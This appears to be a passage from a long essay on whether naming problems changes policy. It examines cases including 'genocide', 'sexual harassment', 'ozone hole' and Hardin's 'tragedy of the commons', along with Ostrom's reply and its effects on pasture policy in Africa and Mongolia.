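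This is strong evidence that a few writers can get a subject discussed, which is part of the first link. It doesn't show whether that discussion affected policy, because the researchers counted posts, not hearings, votes or rules. The articles were also about subjects that already had names. A later study, again co-written by Gary King, suggests that getting a subject discussed may have little further effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, and randomly assigned about 15,000 people to read true or invented news on crime, the economy, the environment or gender equality. The version people read strongly affected what they believed the facts to be, but had roughly no effect on their political attitudes or the policies they wanted, at least in the short term.

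### What politicians do with the news

Politicians might respond to news even when it doesn't change voters' preferences. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) compared 19 studies of whether media coverage influences what politicians attend to. Almost half found a strong influence, four a considerable one, three a weak one and four hardly any.

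Much of the disagreement arose because researchers measured different things. Every study that found a strong influence had measured what Walgrave and Van Aelst call a symbolic agenda, such as the subjects of a president's speeches and press briefings. Researchers who looked at laws and spending found much less influence. A president can mention a subject the day after it appears in the newspapers, whereas a budget needs votes, agreements and often a new agency. In terms of the four links, coverage often gets decision-makers to use a name but seldom changes what they decide.

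Walgrave and Van Aelst also explain that politicians respond to the news because they treat it as a sign of what the public cares about and think silence will look like incompetence or indifference. If they can show concern by making a statement, they have little reason to take on the harder work of passing a law. A name may make such statements easier, since a minister can say "we take the race down very seriously" about sinking wells without proposing any action.

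According to the review, coverage is more likely to make an agency act when the agency is clearly responsible, while shared responsibility "breed[s] little political action". Reports that define a problem clearly and point towards solutions may also have more influence than reports full of qualifications. Both conditions work against an honest account of a structural risk, which usually spreads responsibility widely and contains many qualifications. Such an account has one advantage, because the media seem to influence politicians more on new subjects and on subjects that nobody can observe directly.

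The review is old, and Walgrave and Van Aelst called their theory preliminary. According to *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda*, researchers published more than thirty further studies between 2005 and 2015, with richer data from more countries. Most of this research follows whole issues, such as crime or the environment, and provides little evidence on whether a particular phrase made a difference.

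### Footnotes in policy documents

Researchers have also tried to trace ideas by searching policy documents for references to academic papers. Murat et al., in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, cite an analysis of nearly 11.3 million papers published from 2000 to 2014, which found that only 0.32% were cited in at least one policy document. Overton, a company that runs a different database of policy documents, reports later estimates of 3.9% and 5.8% on its blog. The highest estimate is about eighteen times the lowest, so a researcher who finds no citations to a paper may have searched the wrong database.

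Whether policy documents cite a paper depends largely on its subject. In the study that produced the 5.8% figure, they had cited 47% of papers in development studies and 0.1% of those in drama and theatre. Policy citations also tend to come later than academic ones, so it is too early to judge recent work by them.

Citations are also a poor guide to decisions because of who makes them. *SDG research in policy*, which covers documents on the United Nations' development goals, shows that governments and legislatures, which can change rules, cite research less than think tanks and universities do. They therefore leave less of a record of what they read, as Weiss's interviews with officials would suggest. A citation can also be added after a decision to make it look well founded.

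Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, looked for scientific papers cited in both Republican and Democratic policy documents in the United States. They found few, but these were exceptionally influential among scientists, and the policy documents that cited them received more citations. These citation counts don't show whether acceptance by both parties makes a description more influential, because an important paper on a pressing subject would attract citations from scientists and from both parties anyway.

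Histories of particular names cannot give averages, but they can sometimes show why officials used or avoided a word, because the officials wrote down their reasons.

### "Genocide"

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish Jewish lawyer who had fled to the United States, introduced the word "genocide" in a 1944 book about German rule in occupied Europe. He combined the Greek *genos*, a race or people, with a Latin ending for killing. In 1933 he had already sent a conference of jurists in Madrid a proposal to outlaw two crimes he called "barbarity" and "vandalism", but hardly anyone took up either name.

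The term "genocide" entered policy far more successfully. Prosecutors used it in the Nuremberg indictment in 1945, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Convention on the crime on 9 December 1948. The Convention defines genocide as any of several listed acts, such as killing members of a group, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". Countries that join undertake to prevent and punish the crime.

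It is unclear whether there would have been a treaty without the word "genocide". The murder of Europe's Jews would have horrified governments under any name, and the failure of Lemkin's 1933 proposal suggests that the treaty owed much to those events. However, the Nuremberg prosecutors also had the term "crimes against humanity", and that crime still has no treaty of its own, which suggests that Lemkin's word made a difference. But the cause could equally be Lemkin himself, who spent years pressing delegates to adopt a convention. He supplied the name, the draft remedy and the lobbying, so the effect of the word is hard to separate from the other two.

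The Convention gave later officials a reason to be careful with the word "genocide". On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president (Ferroggiaro, 2001). Over roughly the next hundred days, Hutu extremists killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. On 25 April a White House official told colleagues in *USG Actions on Rwanda* (Steinberg, 1994) that news stories seemed to suggest "we are sitting on our hands". He called America's capacity to end the killing painfully limited, and described efforts to have regional leaders broker a ceasefire between the army and the rebels.

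Democracy Now!'s *Refusing to Call It Genocide* quotes a US government paper on Rwanda from spring 1994, which warned officials that a finding of genocide could commit the United States "to actually 'do something.'" Alan Kreczko, a White House legal adviser, wrote in an email of 26 May that such a finding would create no legal obligation to take particular action, though it would "increase political pressure to do something about it" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2014). In public, the State Department spoke of "acts of genocide". When a reporter asked how many acts of genocide it takes to make genocide, the spokeswoman, Christine Shelley, said she was not in a position to answer. Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, accepted the term on 10 June, about two months into the killing, but the United States still sent no force to stop it.

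These documents are unusually good evidence that officials thought a name could change what they would have to do, since people don't take such trouble to avoid a word they consider harmless. The documents do not show that the officials were right. Steinberg's memo suggests that the government would have done little more if it had used the word in April, but he was defending a policy that newspapers had attacked. His list of measures does not include troops, and a government that had decided against sending them would naturally describe its capacity as limited. Christopher's concession came too late to be a good test of what the word might have achieved earlier.

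Darfur, in western Sudan, provided a better test ten years later. Powell (2004), in *The Crisis in Darfur*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 9 September, concluded that genocide had taken place and that the Sudanese government and the Janjaweed militia were responsible. He based this on a State Department inquiry that, according to the extract in JURIST's *The Crisis in Darfur* (2004), had interviewed 1,136 refugees in Chad. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *United States Declares Genocide in Darfur* counts it as the first time the American government called an ongoing crisis genocide. (Christopher's grudging remark about Rwanda evidently does not qualify.)

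Powell then told the senators that "no new action is dictated by this determination". According to Arab News, he added that people could call it civil war, ethnic cleansing or genocide and "the reality is the same". He said that the United States was already doing everything it could to make the Sudanese government behave responsibly, and that the African Union was willing to send monitors and troops to protect them. In *Secretary of State Colin Powell's Genocide Determination* (2004), Eric Reeves, an American academic who campaigned on Sudan, attacked Powell's position as a "minimalist interpretation" of the Genocide Convention. Salih Booker of the campaign group Africa Action told IPS News, "You don't declare genocide and then fail to act." Crimes of War reported support at the Security Council for more African Union troops but resistance to a stronger threat of sanctions, including from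 China, which held a veto.

Secretary of State Colin Powell said that calling the violence in Darfur genocide changed no decision, but the United States also asked the United Nations to investigate whether genocide had occurred. The resulting commission reported in January 2005 that the Sudanese government had not pursued a policy of genocide, but that war crimes and crimes against humanity had probably taken place. The Security Council referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court that March. The argument over the word may therefore have led to the referral, even though the commission did not accept it. However, Reeves notes that the resolution Powell referred to was already in preparation before he testified, and the violence in Darfur continued for years.

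Rwanda and Darfur together suggest that a name can lose force when officials use it without consequence. In 1994, US officials feared that calling the killings in Rwanda "genocide" would commit them to act. In 2004, Colin Powell used the word for Darfur without promising new action, which gave any foreign minister a precedent for doing the same.

Failure to stop a genocide is closer to a structural problem than genocide itself, which by definition requires intent and so a culprit. Many governments would like the killing to end, but each would rather that another sent the soldiers. The Convention gives all its members the duty to prevent genocide without assigning it to any particular one, and Walgrave and Van Aelst would expect little action under that condition.

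### "Sexual harassment"

The case of Carmita Wood, who had no words for her reason for leaving her job, also shows how quickly a name can spread. Accounts of who coined "sexual harassment" differ. TIME credits a group of women at Cornell University in 1975, while CapRadio credits Lin Farley, who taught there and used the phrase that April when addressing New York City's Commission on Human Rights. The University of Edinburgh's *Sexual harassment* traces it to discussions with Cornell staff and students in 1974. Wood's case inspired the founding of Working Women United in the spring of 1975, according to Alexander Street's *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, and a second group formed in Cambridge, Massachusetts. By August the *New York Times* had run its first story on the subject, according to a Smith College chronology. Farley, quoted by Erin Blakemore,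 later wrote that working women "immediately took up the phrase".

The phrase "sexual harassment" reached the federal government through Eleanor Holmes Norton, who chaired the New York commission that heard Farley. In 1977 she became head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ban on discrimination at work in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1980 the EEOC issued guidelines that treated sexual harassment as a breach of Title VII. They covered unwelcome advances when an employer made submission a condition of the job, based decisions on it, or allowed the conduct to create "an intimidating, hostile, or offensive working environment".

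Six years later the Supreme Court decided *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson*. Mechelle Vinson, a bank employee, said her supervisor had coerced her into sex over several years, and the bank argued that she had lost no pay or promotion. The Court drew on the EEOC's guidelines and ruled unanimously that a hostile environment could break the law even without such a loss. This time the name came before the changed decision, and the same people and texts connect the two.

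Women had begun to sue before Farley's phrase existed, however. Paulette Barnes said that the US Environmental Protection Agency had abolished her job because she refused her superior's advances. In 1974 a federal judge dismissed her claim, treating the matter as a personal relationship that had gone bad. In 1977 an appeals court reversed him and held that she had a claim of sex discrimination. The idea of a hostile environment came from an earlier ruling on racial discrimination. Courts would probably have protected employees in Barnes's position without the phrase, because her case was already under way.

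The phrase "sexual harassment" probably mattered more outside the courts than in them. A judge who sees only unconnected romantic quarrels has no reason to think about Title VII, and a shared name helps show the pattern. An agency also needs a name for a problem before it can write guidelines on it, and people need to know what to complain about. I expect the law would have changed without the phrase, but later, and perhaps only for people who lost their jobs, as Barnes had. Nobody can test this, because Norton's commission held the hearing out of her existing interest in women's employment, and she might have written similar guidelines under a different title.

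A legal remedy also already existed. Title VII banned sex discrimination, an agency enforced it, and victims could sue the employer, not just the harasser. In Kingdon's terms, the policy existed before the problem was recognized, and naming the problem made it clear that the policy applied. Most structural risks have no such statute already in place.

Farley wrote in 2017 that the decades since had been "disappointing", and that the revolution she had imagined had not happened. Complaint counts are a bad measure of progress, because naming harassment can lead more people to complain even as harassment falls. Surveys that ask about particular behaviour are less vulnerable to this problem. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees the federal civil service, asked government employees about unwanted sexual attention in the previous two years. Among women, 42% reported some in both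 1980 and 1987, 44% in 1994 and about 21% in 2016. If the surveys are comparable, harassment changed little in the fourteen years after the guidelines and then halved over the next twenty-two. A researcher who had stopped in 1994 would have concluded that neither the name nor the law had worked.

### "Ozone hole"

Of the three named problems, the ozone hole is most like the overgrazing of a shared pasture. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the layer of ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Any country that used them got the benefit, while all countries shared the damage. The dates do not quite support the common account that the discovery of the hole frightened governments into the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted these gases.

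| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | Countries sign the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer, and a separate resolution sets 1987 as the target for a binding protocol |
| May 1985 | British scientists report large losses of ozone over Antarctica in *Nature* |
| November 1986 | The United States begins to propose a 95% cut in CFC production |
| December 1986 | Formal talks begin |
| September 1987 | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol |
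| March 1988 | Scientists prove that CFCs contribute to the hole |

The Vienna resolution authorised the United Nations Environment Programme to reopen negotiations. The United States and its allies introduced it at the last moment, according to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), which draws on a book by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* says the resolution, adopted two months before the *Nature* paper, made quick action possible after the discovery. So there would have been talks and a deadline even without the hole.

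But the deadline might not have held. European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were "at best unenthusiastic". Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who wrote about the talks at the time, said the hole shocked scientists because it suggested that ozone was disappearing faster than anyone had expected. Satellite data confirmed springtime losses of 40 to 60% over Antarctica. In her account, the discovery set off a burst of research, activism and international meetings, and the American position changed afterwards. That order of events is consistent with an effect but does not establish one.

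Other factors also pushed the United States towards a treaty. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024) draws on declassified papers to show that the Council of Economic Advisers swayed the cabinet and that Reagan gave handwritten guidance on the negotiations. Lee Thomas, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, told TIME that Reagan was particularly supportive once it was clear that business backed the plan and that there was a market for substitutes. Reagan had also had surgery for skin cancer, which George Shultz, his secretary of state, thought might have helped him see the connection.

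The payoffs were also unusually favourable. American government estimates from the period put the cost to the country of cutting CFCs at about 21 billion dollars and the benefit, mostly in cancers avoided, at more than a trillion dollars, even if no other country joined in. A herder in the pasture example loses by holding back alone, but the United States stood to gain many times what it spent, so the most powerful country in the talks was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty then restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. It is therefore hard to say how much naming the problem contributed.

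The scientists had discovered a seasonal thinning of the ozone layer, and "hole" is a metaphor for it. The metaphor works well because a hole in a shield is easy to understand and implies that the shield was once whole and could be mended. Maps made from satellite data gave the same impression by showing the loss as a dark patch over Antarctica. If the discovery did speed up the Montreal Protocol, nobody knows whether the measurements, the maps or the metaphor made the difference, since all three reached the public within a short time.

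Scientific proof seems to have had a clearer effect after the signing. Benedick calls the evidence of March 1988 the "smoking gun" and says that governments then moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty, which went through two major revisions within three years. The revisions mattered a great deal because the 1987 text was weak. David Fahey, a scientist who helped lead the treaty's assessments, told Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football* (2017) that the countries had agreed to build "a brake pedal" that would only make the crash slightly slower. A vivid name may have helped bring governments to Montreal, but the revisions relied on a treaty that allowed for them and on scientists who kept measuring.

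IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the ozone treaties with avoiding 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer in the United States alone, along with 63 million cases of cataract. Such figures come from models of a world without any treaty. Estimating the effect of the phrase "ozone hole" would require a comparison with a world in which governments still had the Vienna resolution, the measurements and the cheap substitutes, but not the phrase. In that world, most of the benefits would probably have come anyway, perhaps a few years later.

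### Names that nobody remembers

All three names are famous, which makes them a biased sample. People remember "sexual harassment" partly because agencies and courts wrote it into law and employers then printed it in staff handbooks. If the EEOC had chosen a different heading in 1980, Farley's phrase might now be known only to historians. A successful law nearly always makes some name familiar, so most successful laws will be associated with a well-known name whether or not the name helped.

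Suppose activists and academics name 300 neglected problems in a decade, and governments act on 15 of them, including 12 they would have acted on without the names. Naming would then have made a difference for only three problems, or 1% of those named, even though a book about the 15 could accurately report that a law followed each name.

Failures are harder to find, but they exist. Lemkin's terms "barbarity" and "vandalism" described much the same wrongs as his later word, "genocide", and came with a proposal for a treaty, which was not adopted. In 1970 the American biologist Arthur Galston used "ecocide", a word modelled on "genocide", for the destruction of Vietnam's forests with herbicides. In 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa were still asking members of the International Criminal Court to make ecocide a crime. Although it has had an easily understood name, a proposed remedy and a body able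 to adopt that remedy, after half a century it had reached only the second link at the international level.

The bias can also make naming look less effective than it is. As Weiss described, an idea can shape a ministry's thinking without anyone noticing. Such an idea leaves no famous name or footnote, so it is also missing from the list of successes. There are probably fewer of these ideas than forgotten phrases, because coining a phrase is easy, but nobody has counted either.

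The three famous names also had advantages that a typical structural risk lacks. Genocide and sexual harassment have perpetrators whom a court can try. Title VII was in force a decade before the term "sexual harassment" came into use, and manufacturers of CFCs could sell substitutes. When a danger comes from rivals who each behave sensibly, and there is no statute to extend and no substitute to sell, its prospects are closer to those of "ecocide", although ecocide does have perpetrators who could be prosecuted.

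## What the phrase "tragedy of the commons" did to policy

The phrase "tragedy of the commons" became as famous as "genocide" or "ozone hole". *Cold War Pastures* (Locher 2013) found 4,320 English-language scientific articles that had cited Hardin's essay by August 2012. In the decades around the essay's publication, many governments took pastures, forests and fisheries out of shared use and put them under state control or into private hands, the two remedies Hardin had offered. This timing doesn't show that the phrase caused the policies, because the idea was more than a century older than the phrase and many of the policies also predated it.

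### The same idea without the phrase

Hardin borrowed the pasture from Lloyd's pamphlet of 1833 but changed the explanation for its overgrazing. In Lloyd's version, when a peasant or his neighbour adds a beast to a crowded common, all the peasant's animals get thinner, but too slightly for him to notice. Lloyd thought private owners would be more careful because each could see the effects of his own actions. Hardin's herders understand the effects and add animals anyway, because they know that the others will. Locher traces this change to game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, which grew rapidly in military research during the Second World War and which Hardin had been applying to human societies since 1963. The change matters for naming because a schoolteacher who weighed the cattle could show Lloyd's peasants the harm, but Hardin's herders already know about it.

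The Cold War also shaped the debate Hardin joined. Americans worried that hunger would push poor countries towards the Soviet Union, and a famine in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967 had shocked the public. In November 1967 the sociologist Kingsley Davis called in the journal *Science* for coercive measures to stabilise the population. Hardin gave a talk on the subject in June 1968, then rewrote it and cut it by half for the same journal. He had wanted to control human breeding since at least 1950, when his biology textbook supported sterilising the "feeble minded". He believed that intelligence was inherited and that the least able people had the most children. He thought appeals for voluntary birth control would make this worse because only educated people would listen. In Locher's reading, the cattle in the essay also stand for the herders' children.

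The economist H. Scott Gordon had made much the same argument about fishing in 1954, without a memorable name for it. Invented numbers can illustrate the model he and Schaefer developed in the 1950s. Suppose *n* boats fish a bay, their long-run daily catch is worth 20*n* − *n*², and each boat costs 4 a day to run. Up to ten boats, a larger fleet catches more. Beyond that, it depletes the stock so much that the total catch shrinks.

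| Boats | Value of the catch | Cost of fishing | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 16 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

A single owner of the bay would send eight boats, each landing fish worth 12. If nobody owns the bay, a ninth boat can join, land fish worth 11 and clear 7 after costs, while the other eight lose 1 each. Boats keep joining until there are sixteen, which only break even and together catch less than the eight did. Gordon concluded, as Hardin later did, that such a resource needs either an exclusive owner or an authority that limits its use.

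Hardin had not read Gordon's article when he wrote his own. Locher found no economics on Hardin's reading lists before 1968, and Hardin told the biologist Edward O. Wilson in a 1979 letter that economists had pointed him to Gordon's article after his own appeared. The two articles therefore allow a rough comparison between an idea with a famous name and the same idea without one. Gordon's article won over specialists in fishery management and then economists in general. According to *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002), the Gordon-Schaefer model has dominated fisheries management since the 1950s. The argument could evidently reach officials through a technical article, and Hardin's phrase brought it to a wider public. The comparison is imperfect because fishery managers already needed a way to set limits, whereas Hardin was writing mainly about births, and few officials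 wanted a quota on those.

### What readers kept

The *Washington Post* printed a shorter version of the essay in May 1969, and by then scholars were citing it. Dietz and colleagues report that only 17 titles in a large bibliography of academic work contained "commons", "common-pool resources" or "common property" before Hardin wrote, compared with 115 by 1984. Scholars published another 573 such works between 1996 and 2000. Alarming news about fish stocks and tropical forests also drove this interest, so the phrase was not its only cause.

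Economists were slower to engage with the essay. Frischmann and colleagues found that few did so in its first decade, and that those who cited it mostly valued it as a good expression for something they already knew. J. H. Dales, for example, explained in 1975 how a lack of property rights leads to overuse, and then added Hardin's "apt phrase". By the early 1980s, citing Hardin in an article on fisheries was close to a formality. In 1989, one group of authors credited him with documenting overuse more fully, although he had given only a few examples. As far as Frischmann and colleagues know, no economist paid much attention to his argument that governments must limit births, which was the point of the essay.

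People took up Hardin's phrase but not his argument for limiting births, and the United States never adopted a general limit. Hardin later campaigned against immigration, and in 1995 he published a collection called *The Immigration Dilemma: Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons*. Others had already attached their own remedies to the phrase. In 1977 Aurelio Peccei, co-founder of the Club of Rome, a group concerned with the limits to economic growth, cited Hardin to argue that nations had to act together to look after the planet. An American school of "new resource economics" cited him in support of private ownership of pastures, wildlife and water. Its members knew that Hardin had offered public control as an alternative, but they dropped it because they thought public agencies served special interests. Hardin himself had praised the federal government's soil conservation in 1950, and in his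 essay he complained about ranchers who pressed the government to allow more animals on public land. Because the phrase has been used to support both joint management of the oceans and the sale of groundwater, it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

Locher thinks the argument spread partly because its simple form is easy to transfer. People applied it to parking spaces, radio frequencies and state budgets, and sometimes to things it did not fit. In 1979 Carroll, Ciscil and Chisholm presented copyright as a way to deal with a similar tragedy involving ideas. But ideas do not wear out, as Frischmann and colleagues point out. Whistling a tune does not use it up the way grazing too many sheep can strip a field. The usual worry about ideas is that too few people will pay for the work of producing them, which is a different problem from overuse.

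### Whether governments acted on it

The claim that the phrase changed policy is easiest to make about African pastures. In 1975 Botswana's government announced a Tribal Grazing Land Policy, hoping to stop overgrazing, make cattle-raising more commercial and narrow the gap between rich and poor. Some scholars see Hardin's thesis directly in the government's White Paper. *Rangeland tenure and pastoral development in Botswana* reports that decades of such programmes, including this policy and another from 1991, shrank the shared grazing land and transferred large tracts to private interests.

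However, private control of Botswana's pastures had begun in the 1930s, when the first boreholes passed into private ownership. In dry country, whoever owns the water controls the grass around it, and only a few wealthy cattle owners could afford to drill. They stood to gain from exclusive grazing rights whatever the government called the problem. If the phrase had an effect in Botswana, it may have made a policy that suited them sound like conservation.

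According to Turner's *The New Pastoral Development Paradigm*, colonial officials elsewhere in Africa had also blamed shared grazing for overstocked land before Gordon or Hardin wrote. Experts also thought that herders loved their cattle too much to sell them, and that people who were always moving on had no reason to look after the land. These beliefs led to programmes to settle herders, reduce their herds and divide up their pastures.

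Much of the later advice came from the American West. According to *The Genesis of Range Science, with Implications for Current Development Policies* (Sayre and Fernandez-Gimenez, 2003), government scientists founded range science after ranchers had stripped large parts of the region in the 1880s and early 1890s. They built it around fences, leases and a fixed number of animals for each area, its "carrying capacity". Before doing any formal research on carrying capacity, they assumed that every range had one. But the number let a national bureaucracy manage a vast and varied territory, and leases gave ranchers something to borrow against. The discipline had taken shape by 1950, and over the next half-century development programmes carried its methods to poorer countries. In Lesotho, planners prescribed fenced pastures, smaller herds and better breeds. When villagers refused, officials concluded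 that the villagers needed more education.

Mongolia is stronger evidence that governments could reach such policies without Hardin. By 1960 its socialist government, which was under Soviet influence, had collectivized all livestock production. The state imported new breeds, dug wells and confined herders to much smaller districts than before. By 1989 its researchers were recommending fences, though these never caught on. One herder told Fernandez-Gimenez, "Fences don't make grass grow." Sayre and Fernandez-Gimenez think the state wanted to control people who moved around and to produce more meat and wool. Two governments with opposite ideologies thus made rather similar recommendations to herders, most of which they had chosen before 1968.

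Forests and inshore fisheries followed a similar course. In the 1960s and 1970s, many governments, particularly in developing countries, passed laws that made them the owners of forests, pastures and coastal fishing grounds. Dietz and colleagues write that many policies of the period drew on the work of resource economists and were "consistent with" Hardin's thesis. The wording is careful, because a policy can be consistent with an essay that its drafters had never read. Nationalising a forest also gives a government the timber, which is a motive that doesn't depend on Hardin's thesis.

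These takeovers sometimes devastated the resources. Suppose a forest regrows 500 trees a year and a village lets each of its hundred households cut five. Neighbours can see each other's woodpiles and fine anyone who takes more. The government then declares the forest its own, forbids the village to enforce its rules, and appoints one ranger for forty villages. A household that still cuts only five trees now expects strangers to take the rest, so it cuts as many as it can. According to Dietz and colleagues, nationalisation typically had this result, and corrupt officials could also collect payments from people who wanted access. This fits Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the officials treated the forest as open to everyone and their law then made it so.

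The evidence that development planners thought in Hardin's terms is stronger than the evidence that this changed their decisions. *'Customs in Common'* (Goldman, 1996) describes a World Bank paper in which Daniel Bromley and Michael Cernea criticized the Bank's own projects. They found that practitioners commonly pictured small producers as destroying the resources they shared, but thought this was wrong for most cases of environmental damage. They also noticed that writers blamed shared ownership when shared land deteriorated, but blamed taxes or other outside circumstances when private land did. A well-known label could produce this kind of bias. But the projects they criticized, such as a livestock scheme in Somalia, failed because planners did not know who held which rights in practice, and planners could have been ignorant of that even if Hardin's phrase had not existed.

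The evidence for the third link is therefore weak. The phrase probably gave officials a short, respectable reason for what they or their advisers already wanted to do, and it may have sped up some decisions. To show that it did more, a historian would need to find officials who changed their plans after encountering the argument, or compare Botswana with a similar country whose officials had not encountered it.

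### Ostrom's reply

Elinor Ostrom recalled being "somewhat taken aback" when she first heard Hardin, because she thought her work with her husband, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, had already proved him wrong. Her main complaint was that he had confused open access with shared ownership. His pasture is "open to all", so nobody can keep anyone else off it. Under shared ownership, a village or a group of families decides who may graze and when, and can turn strangers away. Other scholars had made the same objection by 1975, when Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop wrote that "common property is not everyone's property".

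The anthropologist Robert Netting studied Swiss villages that had shared alpine pastures for centuries without overusing them. He argued that people tend to share land when it yields little, when the yield is unreliable, and when they need a large area to make use of it. Under those conditions, a private plot would hardly be worth fencing. The same villages kept their better land private, so they evidently understood the advantages of private property and used it where it made sense.

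Ostrom compared many such cases, including failures, in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She also objected to using Hardin's story and similar models as metaphors on which to base policy. She thought this was dangerous because conditions that the modeller held fixed for convenience then appear fixed in the world. The prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma cannot change their situation because the police keep them apart, but herders can often talk and change their own rules. An official who thinks of herders as prisoners will look for an outsider to impose rules on them, and may never ask what rules they already have.

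Ostrom and other researchers tested this in the laboratory. When people draw on a shared resource and each decides alone and anonymously, they repeatedly take too much, as Hardin predicted. The researchers then made one change, letting the players talk face to face between rounds. Game theory predicts that this will make no difference, since a herder in the second grazing game, for example, still gains by carrying on after his neighbour has promised to hold back. Yet in experiment after experiment, talking brought groups close to the harvest that was best for all of them. In a 2007 passage that Frischmann and colleagues quote, Ostrom explained that players tend to discuss what they should all do and to build norms that encourage everyone to comply.

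These results give some support to the idea that describing a trap can help people escape it, but the players were describing it to one another. They could ask questions, make promises, and raise the matter again if a harvest went badly. People who read Hardin's essay on their own could do none of this, and Hardin had told them that appeals to conscience were futile.

Talk may work even better in some villages than in the laboratory. The economist Runge argued that many poor herders and farmers would prefer to limit their own use of shared land if they could be sure that the others would too, which means they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Their families have lived beside one another for generations and expect to stay, they all depend on the same unreliable land, and village institutions can assure them that others will limit their use. If he was right, their situation resembles the first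 grazing game, and an outsider who tells them that shared pastures always go bare could weaken the trust they rely on.

### What the reply did to policy

Ostrom's redescription also became influential. About 150 scholars attended the first meeting of the International Association for the Study of Common Property, founded in 1990, and more than 600 attended in 2000. Ostrom received the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009. Her effect on policy towards herders is easier to trace than Hardin's, because her account contradicted the old advice. Experts had wanted for decades to settle herders and shrink their herds. Donors and some governments then began to recommend letting herds move and giving local groups control of shared pastures. In 2001, for example, Mali passed a law committing it to support the movement of livestock. But this change again had more than one cause. Turner also credits ecologists,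 who had found that rainfall affects the growth of grass in dry parts of Africa more than grazing does.

In the years that followed, shared pastures and the movement of herds continued to decline in dryland Africa, and may have declined faster. Turner lists several reasons, including drought, insecurity and officials who still thought badly of herders. He also blames the projects that applied the theory of the commons. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, herders traditionally take their animals 200 to 800 kilometres north when the rains begin and bring them back in the dry season. Heavy grazing damages the annual grasses mainly while they are growing and does very little harm once they have died back to seed, so it is especially important that herds spread out during the rains. No group controls enough land for this journey, so a herder depends on other groups, who let him camp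 near their water and expect the same from him in return.

Designers of these projects had learned from the literature on the commons that a shared resource needs clear boundaries, a defined group of owners and rules against overuse, so they helped villages mark out their territory and formalise who could use it. This made it harder for herders to reach distant pastures and easier for farmers to plough up land that herds needed. The rules were also meant to prevent overstocking, which Turner considers a minor danger in the Sahel because many herders own only a small fraction of the animals in their care and so gain little from it. He judges that the projects most influenced by this thinking generally harmed both livestock movement and land management.

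Blaming Ostrom for this would be unfair, because she insisted that institutions must suit local conditions. But Hardin had offered both public control and private ownership, and many of his readers remembered only one. In both cases, readers took the part of the argument that was easiest to apply with little local knowledge.

Goldman's more basic objection was that scholars who reject Hardin's story still want to know what outside experts should do about other people's land, and that their advice can weaken the local control they mean to protect. Locher has studied Ostrom much as he studied Hardin. According to the abstract reproduced in the blog post *The roots of Ostrom's commons work*, his article connects her theories with the growing American distrust of centralisation in the 1970s and 1980s, and examines her team's dealings with institutions such as USAID, the American aid agency. If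 donors were already losing faith in large state projects, her work may have given them good reasons for a change they would have made anyway.

### Pastures that really are open to all

Hardin's defenders can still claim that he was right about the case he actually described. The laboratory players reproduced it when they could not talk, and the American West came close to it in the 1880s. Federal policy limited each settler to 64 hectares, far too little for a ranch, so ranchers overstocked the surrounding public land, partly to keep rivals off it. Between 1884 and 1893, droughts and blizzards killed large numbers of livestock, and expanses of perennial grass turned to bare ground. Sayre and Fernandez-Gimenez add that lenders from as far away as Scotland had financed the herds. Ranchers in debt could not afford to sell when prices fell in a drought, so easy credit made the damage worse.

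Something similar happened in Mongolia a century later. After the country became a democracy in 1990, its collectives broke up, and nobody took over allocating pasture. People who lost their jobs in the towns took up herding, and in some areas the number of herding households doubled. Herders crowded around roads, settlements and water, and many grazed their winter pastures out of season. After several dry years and very harsh winters, Mongolia had lost seven million animals by the spring of 2002, about 21% of its 1999 herd, although the weather would have killed many of these animals under any system. The herders could still explain the traditional rules of good grazing, but they lacked transport, working wells and anyone to enforce the rules, so describing the trap to them would have achieved little.

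Access to the atmosphere and the high seas is also hard to limit, which is why the phrase still seems apt for climate change and ocean fishing. Hardin later restricted his claim to an "unmanaged" commons, so Ostrom's counterexamples don't refute it. But the narrower version is much less useful as a guide to policy, because an official must first find out whether a pasture has rules to know if the claim applies.

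"The tragedy of open access" would have been a more accurate name, though perhaps a less popular one. It might have led advisers in Mongolia to start by asking which rules had disappeared and who could restore them. One school of advisers there instead started by proposing a survey to map the land and register it parcel by parcel, as someone who had learned "the tragedy of the commons" might.

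## Evidence on whether describing a trap makes people give up

Critics of naming traps fear that a herder who learns the phrase "tragedy of the commons" will do less to save his pasture. If he does do less, he may be discouraged, because he now thinks that neither restraint nor a petition to the council will help. He may be imitating his neighbours, having learned that most of them add animals. Or he may be rationalising, telling himself that one cow is too small to matter or that things are already fair enough. Only discouragement is fatalism, and each response needs a different answer. For example, a discouraged herder needs evidence that a remedy works, while an imitator needs to hear that others are holding back.

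### Stolen wood

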